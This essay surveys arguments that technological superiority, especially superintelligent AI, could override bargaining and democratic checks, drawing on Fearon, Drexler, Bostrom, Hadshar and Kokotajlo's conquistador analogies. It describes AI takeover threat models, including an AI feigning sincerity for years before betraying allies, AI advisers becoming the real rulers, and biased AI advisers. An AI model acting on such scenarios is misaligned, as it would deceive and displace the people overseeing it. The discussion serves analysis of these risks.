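# Whether Technological Superiority Can Make Diplomacy, Bargaining and Liberal Politics Ineffective

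## What the claim says and how to test it

Technological superiority is a lead in tools or weapons large enough to change what one side can do to another without its agreement. Some writers conclude that a side far enough ahead no longer has to compromise with rivals, negotiate with other states, or accept limits set by citizens and institutions. K. Eric Drexler made an early version of this argument in *Engines of Creation*, his 1986 book on molecular machines, and it has returned in the debate about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work.

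Liberal politics is rule limited by elections, rights, courts, a free press and divided powers, in which opponents settle disputes by argument and compromise. If compromise lasts only while every side needs it, a powerful enough invention could end it, regardless of the constitution. But if even a very strong actor still needs things from weaker ones, the invention changes the terms of politics without ending it.

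### Over whom, and ineffective in what sense

The most familiar version of the claim concerns foreign rivals. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* considers whether superintelligence could disable an enemy's command systems and outperform its weapons. It cites a report according to which the only country to have superintelligence might be "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors to the Aztecs".

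A government can also become superior to its own citizens. This raises the worry of power concentration, in which a small group gains great and unchecked power over everyone else. *Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that AI could leave almost all humans with no meaningful say in the decisions that shape their lives. A LessWrong essay, also titled *Extreme power concentration*, emphasises a mechanism that has little to do with weapons, in which AI gradually replaces the need for people and the state therefore has less reason to answer to them.

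The claim also covers the institutions that limit rulers. Checks on power are people and institutions that can refuse, delay, expose or reverse what a powerful actor does. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* describes an actor who uses privileged access to the AI systems inside government administration, law enforcement and information infrastructure to overwhelm such checks. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* adds the army, where autonomous weapons could carry out orders that human soldiers might have refused. In this version, the superior side can be tiny (a president and a few aides, a general, the executives of one company), because it has to get past only the people who could stop it in time and need not be stronger than the whole society.

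Evidence for one version of the claim is weak evidence for another. For example, a state may dominate its neighbours while its own courts still constrain it, and a ruler who has crushed all opposition at home may be powerless abroad.

"Ineffective" is also ambiguous. In the mildest sense, the two sides still reach agreements, but one of them dictates the terms, as in a surrender. In another sense, neither side can trust an agreement to last, so they never make a deal that both would welcome. In the most extreme sense, the stronger side no longer needs anything from the other, including its consent, labour or restraint, so they have nothing left to negotiate about.

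The economist Thomas Schelling offered a way to tell these apart. His book *Arms and Influence* (1966), in a passage reprinted by the Stimson Center, describes diplomacy as bargaining in which each side partly controls what the other wants. Its first chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, contrasts taking what you want with making someone give it to you. Taking does not depend on the victim's wishes, and Schelling wrote that it works "against weeds or floods as well as against armies". Coercion relies on the power to hurt, which he called "bargaining power". It needs a victim who can choose, because it threatens pain that the victim can avoid by giving way.

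An army that threatens to burn a city unless it opens its gates is still bargaining. In its extreme form, the claim requires that the stronger side can take everything it wants, and that the weaker side has no power to hurt it and nothing to withhold. Leverage is whatever the weaker side can withhold or inflict that gives the stronger side a reason to bargain. The online essay *Would concentration of power be bad given offense dominant* points out that the United States has enormous conventional superiority over North Korea but still cannot impose its preferences there, because North Korea has nuclear weapons.

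### Fearon's bargaining model

A simple model gives a clear answer to how much leverage a side keeps when its opponent has better weapons. The political scientist James Fearon originally built it to explain why wars happen, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He reasoned that because war destroys things, two sides that could foresee the result would both do better to agree on it without fighting, and he asked what stops them.

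Suppose two sides can divide a prize worth 1 or fight over it. If they fight, side A wins the whole prize with probability p and side B wins it with probability 1 − p. Fighting also causes losses of a for A and b for B. A's expected value from fighting is therefore p − a, so A prefers any peaceful share larger than that. B's expected value is 1 − p − b, so B prefers any deal that leaves it more than that, which means A's share must be less than p + b. The bargaining range is the set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting, which are those that give A between p − a and p + b.

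In Fearon's example, two players are dividing $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with even odds. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. The range of such splits is as wide as the players' combined costs of fighting, a + b, so some deal exists as long as fighting costs anything.

Now let A be moderately stronger, with p = 0.6 and a = b = 0.1. The range runs from 0.5 to 0.7. A gets the larger share in most of these deals, but B keeps at least 0.3, and the two sides can bargain over 0.2 of the total.

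Technology then gives A an enormous advantage and lets it fight with little loss: p = 0.98, a = 0.01, and b = 0.3. A will accept nothing below 0.97. The formula puts the top of the range at 1.28, but the prize is only 1, so A gets between 0.97 and 1. The claim is most convincing in this case. Even here, though, the model predicts that B will give in without a war. That is still politics, and the two sides still reach an agreement, but A dictates the terms.

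In the last example, A is just as likely to win (p = 0.98), but holding the prize is costly (a = 0.4), perhaps because A would have to garrison hostile towns for twenty years. The value of fighting to A drops to 0.58, so B may keep up to 0.42.

Nothing about A's chances in battle changed between the last two examples, yet the most that B could hope to keep rose from 0.03 to 0.42. The algebra shows why. B's largest possible share is 1 minus (p − a), or (1 − p) + a. Better weapons can push the first part, B's chance of winning, down to zero. The second part is whatever A would suffer, and it can stay large after B has lost any hope of victory. Winning battles does not by itself remove leverage. (B's own cost, b, does not appear in this sum at all. It sets how much A might extract, not how much A might rationally concede.)

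The model sets the limits of a deal but not where the deal falls within them, so B may keep anything from nothing to 0.42 of the prize. In the last example, with b still at 0.3, B's value for fighting is 0.02 − 0.3, which is worse than nothing. If A demanded everything and B believed the demand was final, B would hand over the whole prize. B gets a share only if A thinks B would resist anyway. Fearon suggests that this is one reason small peoples sometimes fight wars they expect to lose, as the Finns did against the Soviet Union and the Chechens against Russia: they want a reputation for being hard to subjugate. Refusing to cooperate with an occupier can do less harm to those resisting than a battle, which may make it the more believable threat.

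Two of the model's assumptions matter for any argument about superiority. The first is that costs are relative to the stakes. Ten thousand dead soldiers would be a small a in a struggle for national survival and a very large one in a quarrel over fishing rights, so comparing arsenals is not enough to determine a. The second is that the winner can simply choose its favourite outcome, as if conquest delivered the prize intact, which it often does not. Suppose that only a fraction v of the prize survives conquest, because the rest depends on skills or labour that the losers can withdraw. A's value for fighting becomes p times v, minus a. With p = 0.98, a = 0.01 and v = 0.6, that comes to about 0.58, and B may again keep about 0.42. B's leverage in this case comes from the skills or labour it can withhold, since it inflicts almost no cost on A.

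Fearon also makes a simplification that matters for the domestic versions of the claim. He treats each state as a single actor and sets aside leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. Such a leader weighs only the part of *a*, his state's losses from fighting, that reaches him. Elections and a free press help make those losses reach him, and replacing conscripts with machines would presumably reduce the part that does.

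### Why deals fail anyway

If a bargaining range nearly always exists, wars between rational leaders need some further explanation. Fearon found two that he thought convincing. (He considered a third, prizes that nobody can divide, but doubted that many exist, since states can usually add money or other issues to a deal.)

Bargaining can fail because each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has a motive to bluff about them. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were nearly certain of their military superiority, and refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria because they believed Japan would not dare attack. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances of winning at about even. Japan could not correct the Russian view, because the Russians had no reason to believe mere announcements and revealing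 the war plan would have spoiled it. Diplomacy can therefore fail because one side wrongly believes it is superior.

The other explanation is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later be able to break it and cannot credibly promise not to. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can make a promise the other should believe.

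Shifts in power produce the same trouble between states. Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 1 every year, and both value each year's share at nine-tenths of the year before. Holding the whole prize forever is then worth 10. A and B are equally strong today, but from next year on A would win a war with probability 0.9. A war would reduce B's payoff by 1. An even split every year would give each side 5, and both would prefer that to fighting. But next year A could abandon the split and demand everything, and B would have to accept because it would be too weak to gain from a war. The most A can offer B now is therefore the whole of this year's prize, worth 1. If B fights today, it can expect half of 10, less the 1 lost to war, which is 4. So B attacks, even though neither side has lied or misjudged anything. In Fearon's account, the declining side attacks to avoid the peace it would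 later have to accept, even if it does not fear a later attack.

Powell (2006) traced several kinds of commitment problem to large, rapid shifts in the distribution of power. The period when one side is gaining superiority is therefore dangerous in itself, which is why some writers worry about preventive war over a future lead in AI. A lead that has stopped growing is less of a problem in this respect, because a deal that fits today's balance of power will also fit tomorrow's.

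Concessions can also shift power when they give up a source of strength. In 1939 the Finnish government refused to cede some small islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad, in large part because it expected him to use the gain to press for more. A weaker side has the same worry about trading away its leverage. The rising side can sometimes help by limiting its own new strength, or by letting the other side make compensating gains, as European powers did under the old balance-of-power system. Technology might even help make up for the lack of an authority to enforce agreements between countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions that advanced AI could give countries a way to make binding commitments, though it also warns about a race to build it.

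None of this lets anyone predict a particular war. Gartzke (1999) argued in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a given dispute leads to fighting is close to random. But the model can show where leverage comes from, and what a new technology would have to remove to make bargaining ineffective.

A technology that removed it everywhere would confer a decisive strategic advantage. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry by Pablo, defines this as superiority sufficient for complete domination of the world. The term goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The entry adds that what counts as such an advantage depends on circumstances, since a weapon sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today. In the model, *p* would have to be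 close to 1 and *a* close to 0 against every opponent, including all of them together. Rendall and colleagues write that such an advantage could replace international anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, with hierarchy.

That requires far more than the ability to win a war. Fearon took up the question thirty years after his model, in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He argued that a state that can still destroy some of an attacker's cities is dangerous to invade, even with swarms of AI-guided drones, and can resist extortion over its truly vital interests. The drones raise p, but a stays high because the attacker could still lose cities.

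### Three test questions

To find out whether superiority made politics ineffective in a given case, one can ask:

1. Could the stronger side take what it wanted at a bearable cost?
2. Could it keep and use it without the weaker side's cooperation?
3. Did negotiation or institutional limits change the outcome?

The claim holds in full only where the answers are yes, yes and no. Many cases will give a mixture, because the questions cover different things. The first is about the fighting and the losses it brings, with "bearable" measured against what the stronger side stood to gain. The second is about everything afterwards. An army may seize a port in a morning and then find that no one will pilot the ships or collect the customs. The answer to the first question is then yes and the answer to the second is no, and the harbour pilots still have leverage despite the army's weapons. The reverse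 can also happen, where a possession would be easy to keep but ruinous to capture.

Answering yes to the first two questions does not settle the third. A government might be able to take a territory and run it alone, but hold back because its own parliament refuses the money. A signed treaty does not prove that negotiation mattered, either. If the text repeats what the stronger side demanded on the first day, the weaker side simply gave in. Bargaining or refusal mattered if it caused the stronger side to end up with less than it wanted, or with something different. Showing that the stronger side failed to get its way is not enough, since cost alone may have stopped it.

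The third question is the hardest to answer because it requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. For past events, historians can at least compare the opening demands with the final terms. In an experiment, researchers can change one side's abilities and run the bargaining again, but only in the setting they built. For a future coup or superintelligence, any answer is a forecast, and it usually rests on a guess about a, the losses the weaker side could still impose.

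## Drexler's argument of 1986 and what later writers added

*Engines of Creation* is mostly hopeful. Drexler, an engineer, proposed programmable molecular machines called assemblers, which would join molecules one by one into almost any product, including more assemblers. He expected them to heal the sick and open up space. Chapter 11, "Engines of Destruction", covers what could go wrong. In a passage of that chapter titled "Engines of Power", he considers what governments would do with assemblers and advanced AI.

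Drexler begins by arguing that the first state to make breakthroughs in assemblers and AI might acquire a decisive military force before anyone could respond. Arms races usually leave rivals time to respond, because a country that invents a better missile still has to build factories and find the money. Assemblers could build the factories as well as the weapons, and AI could do much of the design work. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the book's anniversary edition, Drexler (2006) estimated that a ten-kilogram molecular factory could turn out ten kilograms of products in hours. If such a factory took a whole day to copy itself, and every copy did the same, there would be more than ten million tonnes of factories after thirty days, provided materials and energy did not run out first.

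Such a force could also do more than a nuclear arsenal, which can destroy a city but cannot police it or find its dissidents. Drexler thought AI and molecular machines could do this work, so a state could use them to infiltrate a territory and then govern it. In Schelling's terms, nuclear weapons are mainly useful for hurting an enemy, while Drexler's machines would be useful for taking and keeping territory. If Drexler was right, the answer to the second test question would be yes, because a conqueror could run what it had seized without help from the people living there.

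Drexler then applies the same reasoning to a state's own population. Governments have always depended on people as workers, police and soldiers. With the new machines, a government could fill the environment with tiny surveillance devices and have software listen to every conversation, which would otherwise take an enormous number of human listeners. But he argues that it might not need to control people at all. Most people make, move or grow things, or raise the children who will. Assemblers could take over that work, and AI could replace engineers, administrators and even leaders, so states could "simply discard people".

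Drexler thought that what happens next depends on whether the state exists to serve the people or the people exist to serve the state. Democracies roughly fit the first description. A democratic government that no longer needed its citizens could stop using them as taxpayers and bureaucrats, which they might find quite pleasant. A totalitarian state might kill them. Such states murdered millions of their own citizens in the twentieth century, even though they needed workers and mass murder was difficult to organise. The new machines would remove both obstacles. Drexler concluded that the world could not afford to let an oppressive state take the lead.

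This reassurance about democracies depends on citizens keeping control of a government that no longer needs them. Drexler's test covers what a state is like before the machines arrive, and he says little in the passage about what would keep it that way afterwards. Elections and courts might be enough. But if governments respect elections partly because they need taxes and soldiers, the technology that frees citizens from being used by the state also removes one source of their leverage over it.

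The physical premise has not held up very well. Drexler dropped the tiny self-replicating machines in favour of desktop factories, which he judged simpler and more efficient. (He blamed a misreading of his book for the popular fear of "gray goo", runaway replicators that consume the world.) A National Research Council committee reviewed the idea in 2006 and found that the performance of such systems could be calculated in theory but not predicted with confidence. The revision does not undermine the political argument, since a government needs cheap, fully automated production, not free-roaming machines. Most later versions of the argument rely mainly on AI, and need molecular machines only as something AI might later invent, if at all.

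### When a lead becomes permanent

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom replaced Drexler's state with a "project", which could be a government programme, a company or a small group of researchers. He asked whether the leading project would gain a decisive strategic advantage. His answer depends on how far the leader is ahead of its nearest rival and how long it takes to get from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A lead of a few months is enough if that transition takes days, but if it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

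Suppose one project is a year ahead of another. If capability, however one measures it, doubles every five years, the leader is only about 15 percent more capable. If it doubles every month, the leader is 4,096 times as capable. This is why writers who expect very rapid progress worry about leads that would hardly matter in an ordinary industry.

Even a 4,096-fold lead closes if progress eventually slows, because the follower reaches the same level a year later. To make the lead permanent, the leader has to use that year to stop the follower, perhaps by sabotaging its computers, buying up the hardware or threatening it into a treaty. Bostrom calls the result a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. According to *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), a singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the major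 features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

Neither power follows directly from winning a war. A conqueror might defeat every foreign army and then lose control to its own generals. A singleton also need not be a tyranny. Bostrom counts a world democracy as one, and even a set of self-enforcing global norms, so citizens might keep a great deal of politics inside it, although bargaining between independent powers at the top disappears.

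Bostrom also thought that a leader might decline to use its advantage, because people have scruples, fear the small chance of disaster, and quarrel over who would end up in charge. He expected an AI acting for itself to be less inhibited by such things. Rivals may not want to wait to see whether the leader holds back. Zweibelson (2023), who directs a strategy group at the US Space Command, described a "singleton paradox", in which a singleton could end war or could provoke a catastrophic one between those who have it and those still trying to build their own. The second possibility is an extreme case of Fearon's commitment problem.

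### Liberal norms without a balance of power

In his 2024 essay *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered whether liberal norms could still restrain a leader that held nearly all the power. ("Clippy" is an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips and would use human bodies as raw material.) He focused on "boundaries", such as property, bodily autonomy and national borders, which let people with different values live side by side. In the picture of AI risk he examines, only hard power or ethics can make a boundary hold, and the feared AI has all the power and no ethics, so nothing stops it from violating people's boundaries.

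Carlsmith replies that people often do have the ethics. He imagines a sect of humans who love paperclips. They are honest, kind and law-abiding, and a liberal society has no right to interfere with the boxes of paperclips stacked in their backyards. But they are cleverer and better organised than everyone else, and over some decades they become more powerful than all other groups combined without breaking any rules. Their neighbours might then wonder whether the sect will keep behaving this way.

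Carlsmith stipulates that they do last, to separate two complaints. If the sect killed people or stole from them, it would violate the basic terms of cooperation between groups and justify a violent defence. If it merely ended up owning most of the universe and filled it with paperclips, he would still consider that a catastrophic waste, but it would be closer to losing a competition. Superiority can therefore leave people's rights intact while ending their influence over the future. Drexler's contrast between benign and murderous states doesn't clearly cover this outcome.

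Political tolerance has practical advantages as well as moral ones. It saves resources that people would otherwise use in conflict, and it attracts talent, as when many European scientists, including Germans, worked on the American atomic bomb rather than for the Nazis. But Carlsmith notes that many of these benefits come from helping agents of roughly comparable power avoid fighting each other. When one side no longer gains anything from cooperating, it has only ethical reasons to be tolerant.

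Ethical restraint can still have an effect. In Fearon's model, a leader who hates subjugating others has a high *a*, even if conquest would kill none of their soldiers. But the restraint depends entirely on the stronger side, and the weaker side can do little to restore it if it fades or if someone less scrupulous takes over. It is also hard to count on, because the people most willing to seize power probably have fewer scruples than most.

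Carlsmith leaves room for a practical case for liberalism. He expects there may be crucial stages on the way to very advanced AI when humans and AI systems have comparable power, at least in expectation, and he thinks fair terms offered then could reduce the need to trust anyone with overwhelming power later. A commenter on the essay was less sure, because an AI can make more copies of itself, while a human who wants allies has to be charming or share the spoils. The commenter added that an AI might be able to act sincerely for years and then betray its allies at the best moment, which few humans can do. Another commenter suggested that, instead of relying on trust, two AIs could jointly build a third to carry out their deal, then hand over their resources to it in small alternating steps. If that worked, it would address the commitment problem directly, but it would not help a party with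 no resources to hand over.

### Democracies at risk

Drexler's worst case was an oppressive state. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the research organisation Forethought, includes democracies among the states at risk in her 2025 profile of extreme power concentration for 80,000 Hours. Earlier machines shifted power, for instance from landowners to factory owners, but they automated one kind of work at a time, so people could move on to other work. Advanced AI might automate most kinds at once. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Anyone running an undertaking on that scale has to persuade many people that it is at least tolerable, but someone with a large enough AI workforce would not have to.

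One way this could concentrate power is through a direct power grab, such as a coup. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, but autonomous weapons could make them more likely. Hadshar and two co-authors examine this danger in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups.

Wealth is another route, and it need not involve force. If AI companies paid most of a country's taxes, its government would lose its selfish reason to keep the population healthy, educated and content. Other writers have called this problem the intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment. Elections could continue, but AI might change the economy so much between votes that the results decided little. A democracy could then discard its people, as Drexler described, but without killing them.

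Hadshar also worries about public understanding, which Drexler's argument did not cover. Nearly everyone would lose from extreme concentration of power, including most people who are powerful today, so one would expect them to unite against it if they noticed in time. Secrecy, speed, targeted persuasion and AI advisers slightly biased towards the companies that built them could all keep them from noticing. She calls this the least studied of the dangers and thinks it would probably not be enough by itself to bring about such concentration.

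She expects these processes to reinforce one another, and illustrates this with an invented history of a company called Apex AI. Apex is the first to automate AI research, and fear of China leads the US government to put all American AI development under a council on which Apex holds three of nine seats. Apex also supplies the council's software. When the president proposes blocking a merger that Apex wants, the council's economic models predict disaster and the proposal is quietly dropped. By 2035 the executives could seize the council outright but have no reason to, since their systems already draft most of its proposals and evaluate the options. Every institution in this story is still in place, and officials still meet and vote, but neither the meetings nor the votes change the outcome, so the answer to the third test question is no.

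The story is meant as an illustration, and Hadshar says that experts disagree about which route matters most. She also gives several reasons why power might stay dispersed: progress could level off, competition could put good AI in many hands, and ambitious people may hesitate to attempt a coup with systems that might turn on them. Remedies can also make things worse. Stronger government oversight of AI companies, for example, makes a corporate power grab harder but an official one easier. She favours measures including training AI to obey the law, auditing it for secret loyalties and giving legislatures access to the best systems. All are meant to restore some of the refusal and scrutiny that human staff used to provide.

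### Escape from politics

The investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, hoped that technology would overtake politics. In *The Education of a Libertarian* (Cato Unbound, 2009), he wrote that he no longer believed "that freedom and democracy are compatible". He had spent years arguing for free markets and had concluded that the public did not want them. The response to the financial crisis, with more debt and more government, ended whatever hope he still had for politics. He thought voting would not fix this, so libertarians should look for "an escape from politics in all its forms".

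He named three places to escape to. The internet could host new communities, and perhaps a currency that no government controlled, which he described as PayPal's founding vision. Outer space offered limitless room, but rockets had improved so little since the 1960s that he did not expect much before the second half of this century. The third was the ocean, where he considered seasteading, or building permanent settlements at sea, realistic though risky.

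Drexler and Thiel both imagine one party becoming so capable that it no longer has to reach agreement with the other. Drexler feared this would happen with a government that no longer needed its people, while Thiel wanted it for people who hoped to live without their government. Thiel's version sounds milder because his settlers leave everyone else alone, but the effect on those who stay depends on who leaves. If a small rich group takes its taxes and skills elsewhere, that changes what is possible for the rest.

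Thiel was more cautious than his reputation suggests. He warned against assuming that technology has a will of its own or guarantees freedom, and admitted that an escape into virtual worlds might be "more imaginary than real". He described "a deadly race between politics and technology" whose outcome was uncertain. In a later interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Peter Thiel on Stagnation, Innovation, and What Not To Name Your Company*, he was still asking which would outpace the other, and called AI "slightly overhyped". Daily Friend's opinion piece *What's the deal with Peter Thiel* (2026) accuses him and others in Silicon Valley of having moved from escaping state power to co-opting it. If the accusation is fair, it suggests that even a very rich man who strongly wanted to escape politics found government worth having on his side, although one career is weak evidence for a general conclusion.

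### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson had already attacked an assumption that Drexler and Thiel share in *Dreams of Autarky* (1999). Hanson thought that futurists habitually expect too much autarky (self-sufficiency). Human minds evolved in small tribes that made nearly everything they used, but modern people are rich because they specialise and trade. A product sold in one country contains parts from several others, made from materials mined elsewhere, and the gains from specialising far exceed the cost of transport. More advanced production has so far meant depending on more people.

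Molecular factories were one of his examples. When he wrote, manufacturing made up about 15 percent of GDP, and the physical equipment for it about 5 percent. Precise control over atoms could directly make only that equipment cheap. A box that could build anything from a design would also have to handle quality control, waste and repairs by itself, which requires very advanced AI. So the half of Drexler's argument about molecular manufacturing depends on the half about AI.

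Hanson was equally doubtful about a "local singularity", in which one small group improves its technology so quickly that it takes over everything. Innovations in one place depend on advances everywhere else. Chips, for example, keep getting harder to improve, and the work continues because a growing world economy can pay for it. A small group could break away only if progress in its field depended solely on its own discoveries and that field alone were enough to take over the world. He knew of no such technology. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, a blog post written 27 years after Drexler's book, he added that Drexler had argued carefully that advanced molecular manufacturing was possible but had given no real argument that it would come suddenly. Similarly, the fact that modern jets can circle the world in a day or so does not show that the first industrial nation could have conquered it.

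The objection applies at least as strongly to Thiel's hopes. The Seasteading Institute's *Robin Hanson on the locality assumption* accepts that no general law makes local production better, and that self-sufficiency enthusiasts tend to assume otherwise. A floating town that imports its medicines and machine parts has to stay on good terms with people on land.

Hanson granted that autarky is physically possible but argued that isolated groups fall behind connected ones, so few will choose isolation. Hadshar's profile raises the same difficulty when it considers whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. A country that starts with half of world output and grows at 30 percent a year, while everyone else grows at 3 percent, would have 99 percent after about twenty years. But according to 80,000 Hours, it would have to start with more than half, give up gains from trade and stop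 its technology from spreading, all at once. No country today meets the first condition, since none has more than about a quarter of world output.

The usual reply is that AI could reverse the trend, because specialisation makes people depend on each other only while people are the specialists. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said that labour is valuable, that nearly everyone can sell it, and that nobody can simply take it from them. Employers also cannot easily buy more of it at short notice, since workers have particular skills, refuse some tasks and take decades to raise. AI systems can do many kinds of work, and their owner can copy them for the price of the computing power. A group with enough of them could have a full division of labour inside its own data centres.

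Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk, had anticipated part of this in *Re: Dreams of Autarky* (1999), an email reply to Hanson. He agreed that a small laboratory could not take over the world with molecular machines and guessed that a takeover would more likely require a large country, but he made an exception in case AI could already do much of the design work by then. Hanson's forecast about AI is the weakest part of his essay today. He thought that software with broad common sense was unlikely any time soon, except perhaps by copying human brains, and that leaving work that required general knowledge to people would usually stay cheaper. Chatbots that write, program and answer questions on almost any subject have made that forecast out of date, although they have not made anyone self-sufficient.

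Better AI does not refute the rest of his case. AI runs on chips and electricity, and Hadshar concedes that a shortage of computing power would slow the copying down. Whoever makes the chips or runs the power stations keeps some leverage until machines can do that work too. Hanson may well be right that advanced economies will remain deeply interdependent, but this could still be of little use to most people. A commenter on *Seq Rerun Dreams of Autarky*, a discussion thread about Hanson's 2008 restatement of the argument, observed that interdependence does people no good if they are not part of it. A government could depend heavily on foreign chipmakers and hardly at all on its own citizens. It would then have to keep negotiating abroad but would lose one of its main reasons to negotiate at home.

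## Spanish and Portuguese conquests in the early sixteenth century

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three small groups that took over large parts of the world, whereas Hanson knew of no technology that would let one small group take over all of it. Between 1506 and the 1530s, Hernán Cortés, Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque brought down the Aztec and Inca empires and seized major ports of the Indian Ocean, though each rarely had much more than a thousand European soldiers. Kokotajlo, who writes about the future of AI, thinks this makes it easier to believe that a small AI could do something similar.

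The records of the Spanish and Portuguese conquests are patchy and self-serving. According to the historian Camilla Townsend's *Burying the White Gods* (2003), Cortés's letters are the only documents on the conquest of Mexico that were certainly written at the time by someone who was there. Cortés had left Cuba without the governor's permission, so he had good reason to exaggerate his success to the king.

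### Cortés and Tlaxcala

Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, a few cannons and around fifteen horses. He soon learned through his translators that the Aztecs taxed many cities that hated them, and he realized that his best chance was to turn those cities against the Aztecs. In July he sent one ship to Spain with news, scuttled the others so that his men could not turn back, and marched inland towards the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan.

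On the way, Cortés reached Tlaxcala, an independent state that had resisted the empire for decades. The Tlaxcalans opposed him, and *Native conquistadors*, by the archaeologist David Carballo (2021), describes battles there in early September. Cortés wrote that he burned more than ten villages, including one of over three thousand houses, and that the Tlaxcalans made peace to save their homes and families. As Townsend points out, they already had one powerful enemy and could not risk making another.

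Tlaxcala then gave the Spaniards tens of thousands of experienced warriors, local knowledge, food and a safe place to retreat to. Carballo thinks the two sides understood the alliance differently. In central Mexico, a dominant city collected taxes but largely left its subjects' politics, religion and economy alone, whereas Spain was beginning to rule its American territories directly. The Tlaxcalans could reasonably expect more independence than Spain intended to allow.

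The Aztec emperor, Moctezuma, offered annual tribute if the Spaniards would stay away, and apparently tried at least twice to have them killed. But in November he let them into the city. Townsend argues that he knew by then that the Spaniards won battles in the open field. Even a victory could have ruined him, because a slow and bloody one close to the capital would have encouraged his subjects to revolt.

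Cortés claimed that he arrested Moctezuma within about a week of arriving and ruled through him for months. Townsend doubts this, because he had only about five hundred Spaniards in a city of a quarter of a million people. She thinks the arrest came around April 1520, when a larger Spanish force landed to arrest Cortés. He defeated that force and recruited its survivors, but the people of Tenochtitlan rebelled and drove him out. Between four and six hundred Spaniards died, along with at least a thousand Tlaxcalans. The rest took refuge in Tlaxcala, without which the expedition would probably have ended.

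By late April 1521, Cortés had 86 horsemen, 118 men with crossbows or early firearms, about 700 foot soldiers and 18 cannons. Tenochtitlan fell later that year. According to Kokotajlo's summary, he had 13 boats and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies for the final assault, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors with 400 boats. These figures are very rough, but even the lowest estimate of his allies means about eighty allied warriors for every Spaniard.

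### Pizarro and Albuquerque

Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during an epidemic and a civil war. The emperor, Atahualpa, had just defeated his brother in that war. He agreed to meet Pizarro, who claimed to come in peace. The Spaniards ambushed Atahualpa at the meeting, took him hostage and spent months giving orders through him. They then killed him and allied with local forces, including some Inca generals, to take the capital, Cuzco.

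The Spaniards went on ruling through puppets, mainly Manco Inca. He eventually escaped and led a revolt that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco. Spanish control was not complete until 1572. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Jason Dyck, 2024), a review of eight recent books, reports that the Incas captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. It also mentions thousands of Cañari warriors, from what is now Ecuador, who fought on the Spanish side.

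Unlike Cortés and Pizarro, Albuquerque aimed to seize the ports that controlled trade across the Indian Ocean, a plan he helped the Portuguese king make in 1506. He usually had about a thousand soldiers and more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro, but like them he relied on local allies. His opponents also had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannons than he did.

Albuquerque's main advantage was at sea. Macmillan's *A Portuguese Empire of Commerce*, a textbook account, explains that Portuguese ships could outmanoeuvre and outgun rival fleets and destroy coastal fortifications. The Portuguese took Hormuz, Goa and Malacca by force from small, weak states. They later obtained Macao from China, a far stronger opponent, through bribery and negotiation. Kokotajlo considers Albuquerque's plan complete by 1513, but the Portuguese never captured Aden, near the entrance to the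 Red Sea. Scroll.in's *A historian re-examines India's past through its relationship with the Indian Ocean* calls this a gap in their system.

### Kokotajlo's argument and its critics

Kokotajlo argued that an AI starting out in a single laboratory could take over without first becoming stronger than the rest of the world combined. None of the three conquerors was close to being that strong. They had better technology, but their guns were slow to reload and their armour did not always protect them.

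Kokotajlo imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it and leaving. They would have known the country far better than Cortés did, but Kokotajlo doubts that they would have conquered Mexico. He guesses that they would have lacked the Europeans' experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, the Portuguese had spent over a century building forts and taking ports around Africa, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. They had learned how to win allies and when they could get away with breaking a promise.

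In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo calls military takeover "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Each victory brings allies who help win the next battle, so a conqueror does not have to defeat everyone at once. He imagines that people with AI advisers might defeat people without them, and that the advisers might by then have become the real rulers. He admits he is not a historian and that these cases prove nothing about AI.

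His choice of successful conquerors may bias his argument. He replies that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, so he left out no comparable failures there. But when asked about failures after the talk, he mentioned perhaps a dozen expeditions that wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. North Africa is a better counterexample. Portugal and the Habsburgs spent huge amounts of money and manpower there with little success, according to the Asian Review of Books' review of political scientist J. C. Sharman's *Empires of the Weak*.

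Another objection is that disease was more decisive in the Americas than military superiority, a view that StrategyPage's *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion* attributes to Sharman. Smallpox killed many people on all sides during the war in Mexico. Critics including Matthew Barnett pressed Kokotajlo on disease, and he added that his conclusion might apply only in times of chaos and disruption. He withdrew that caveat after reading three history books.

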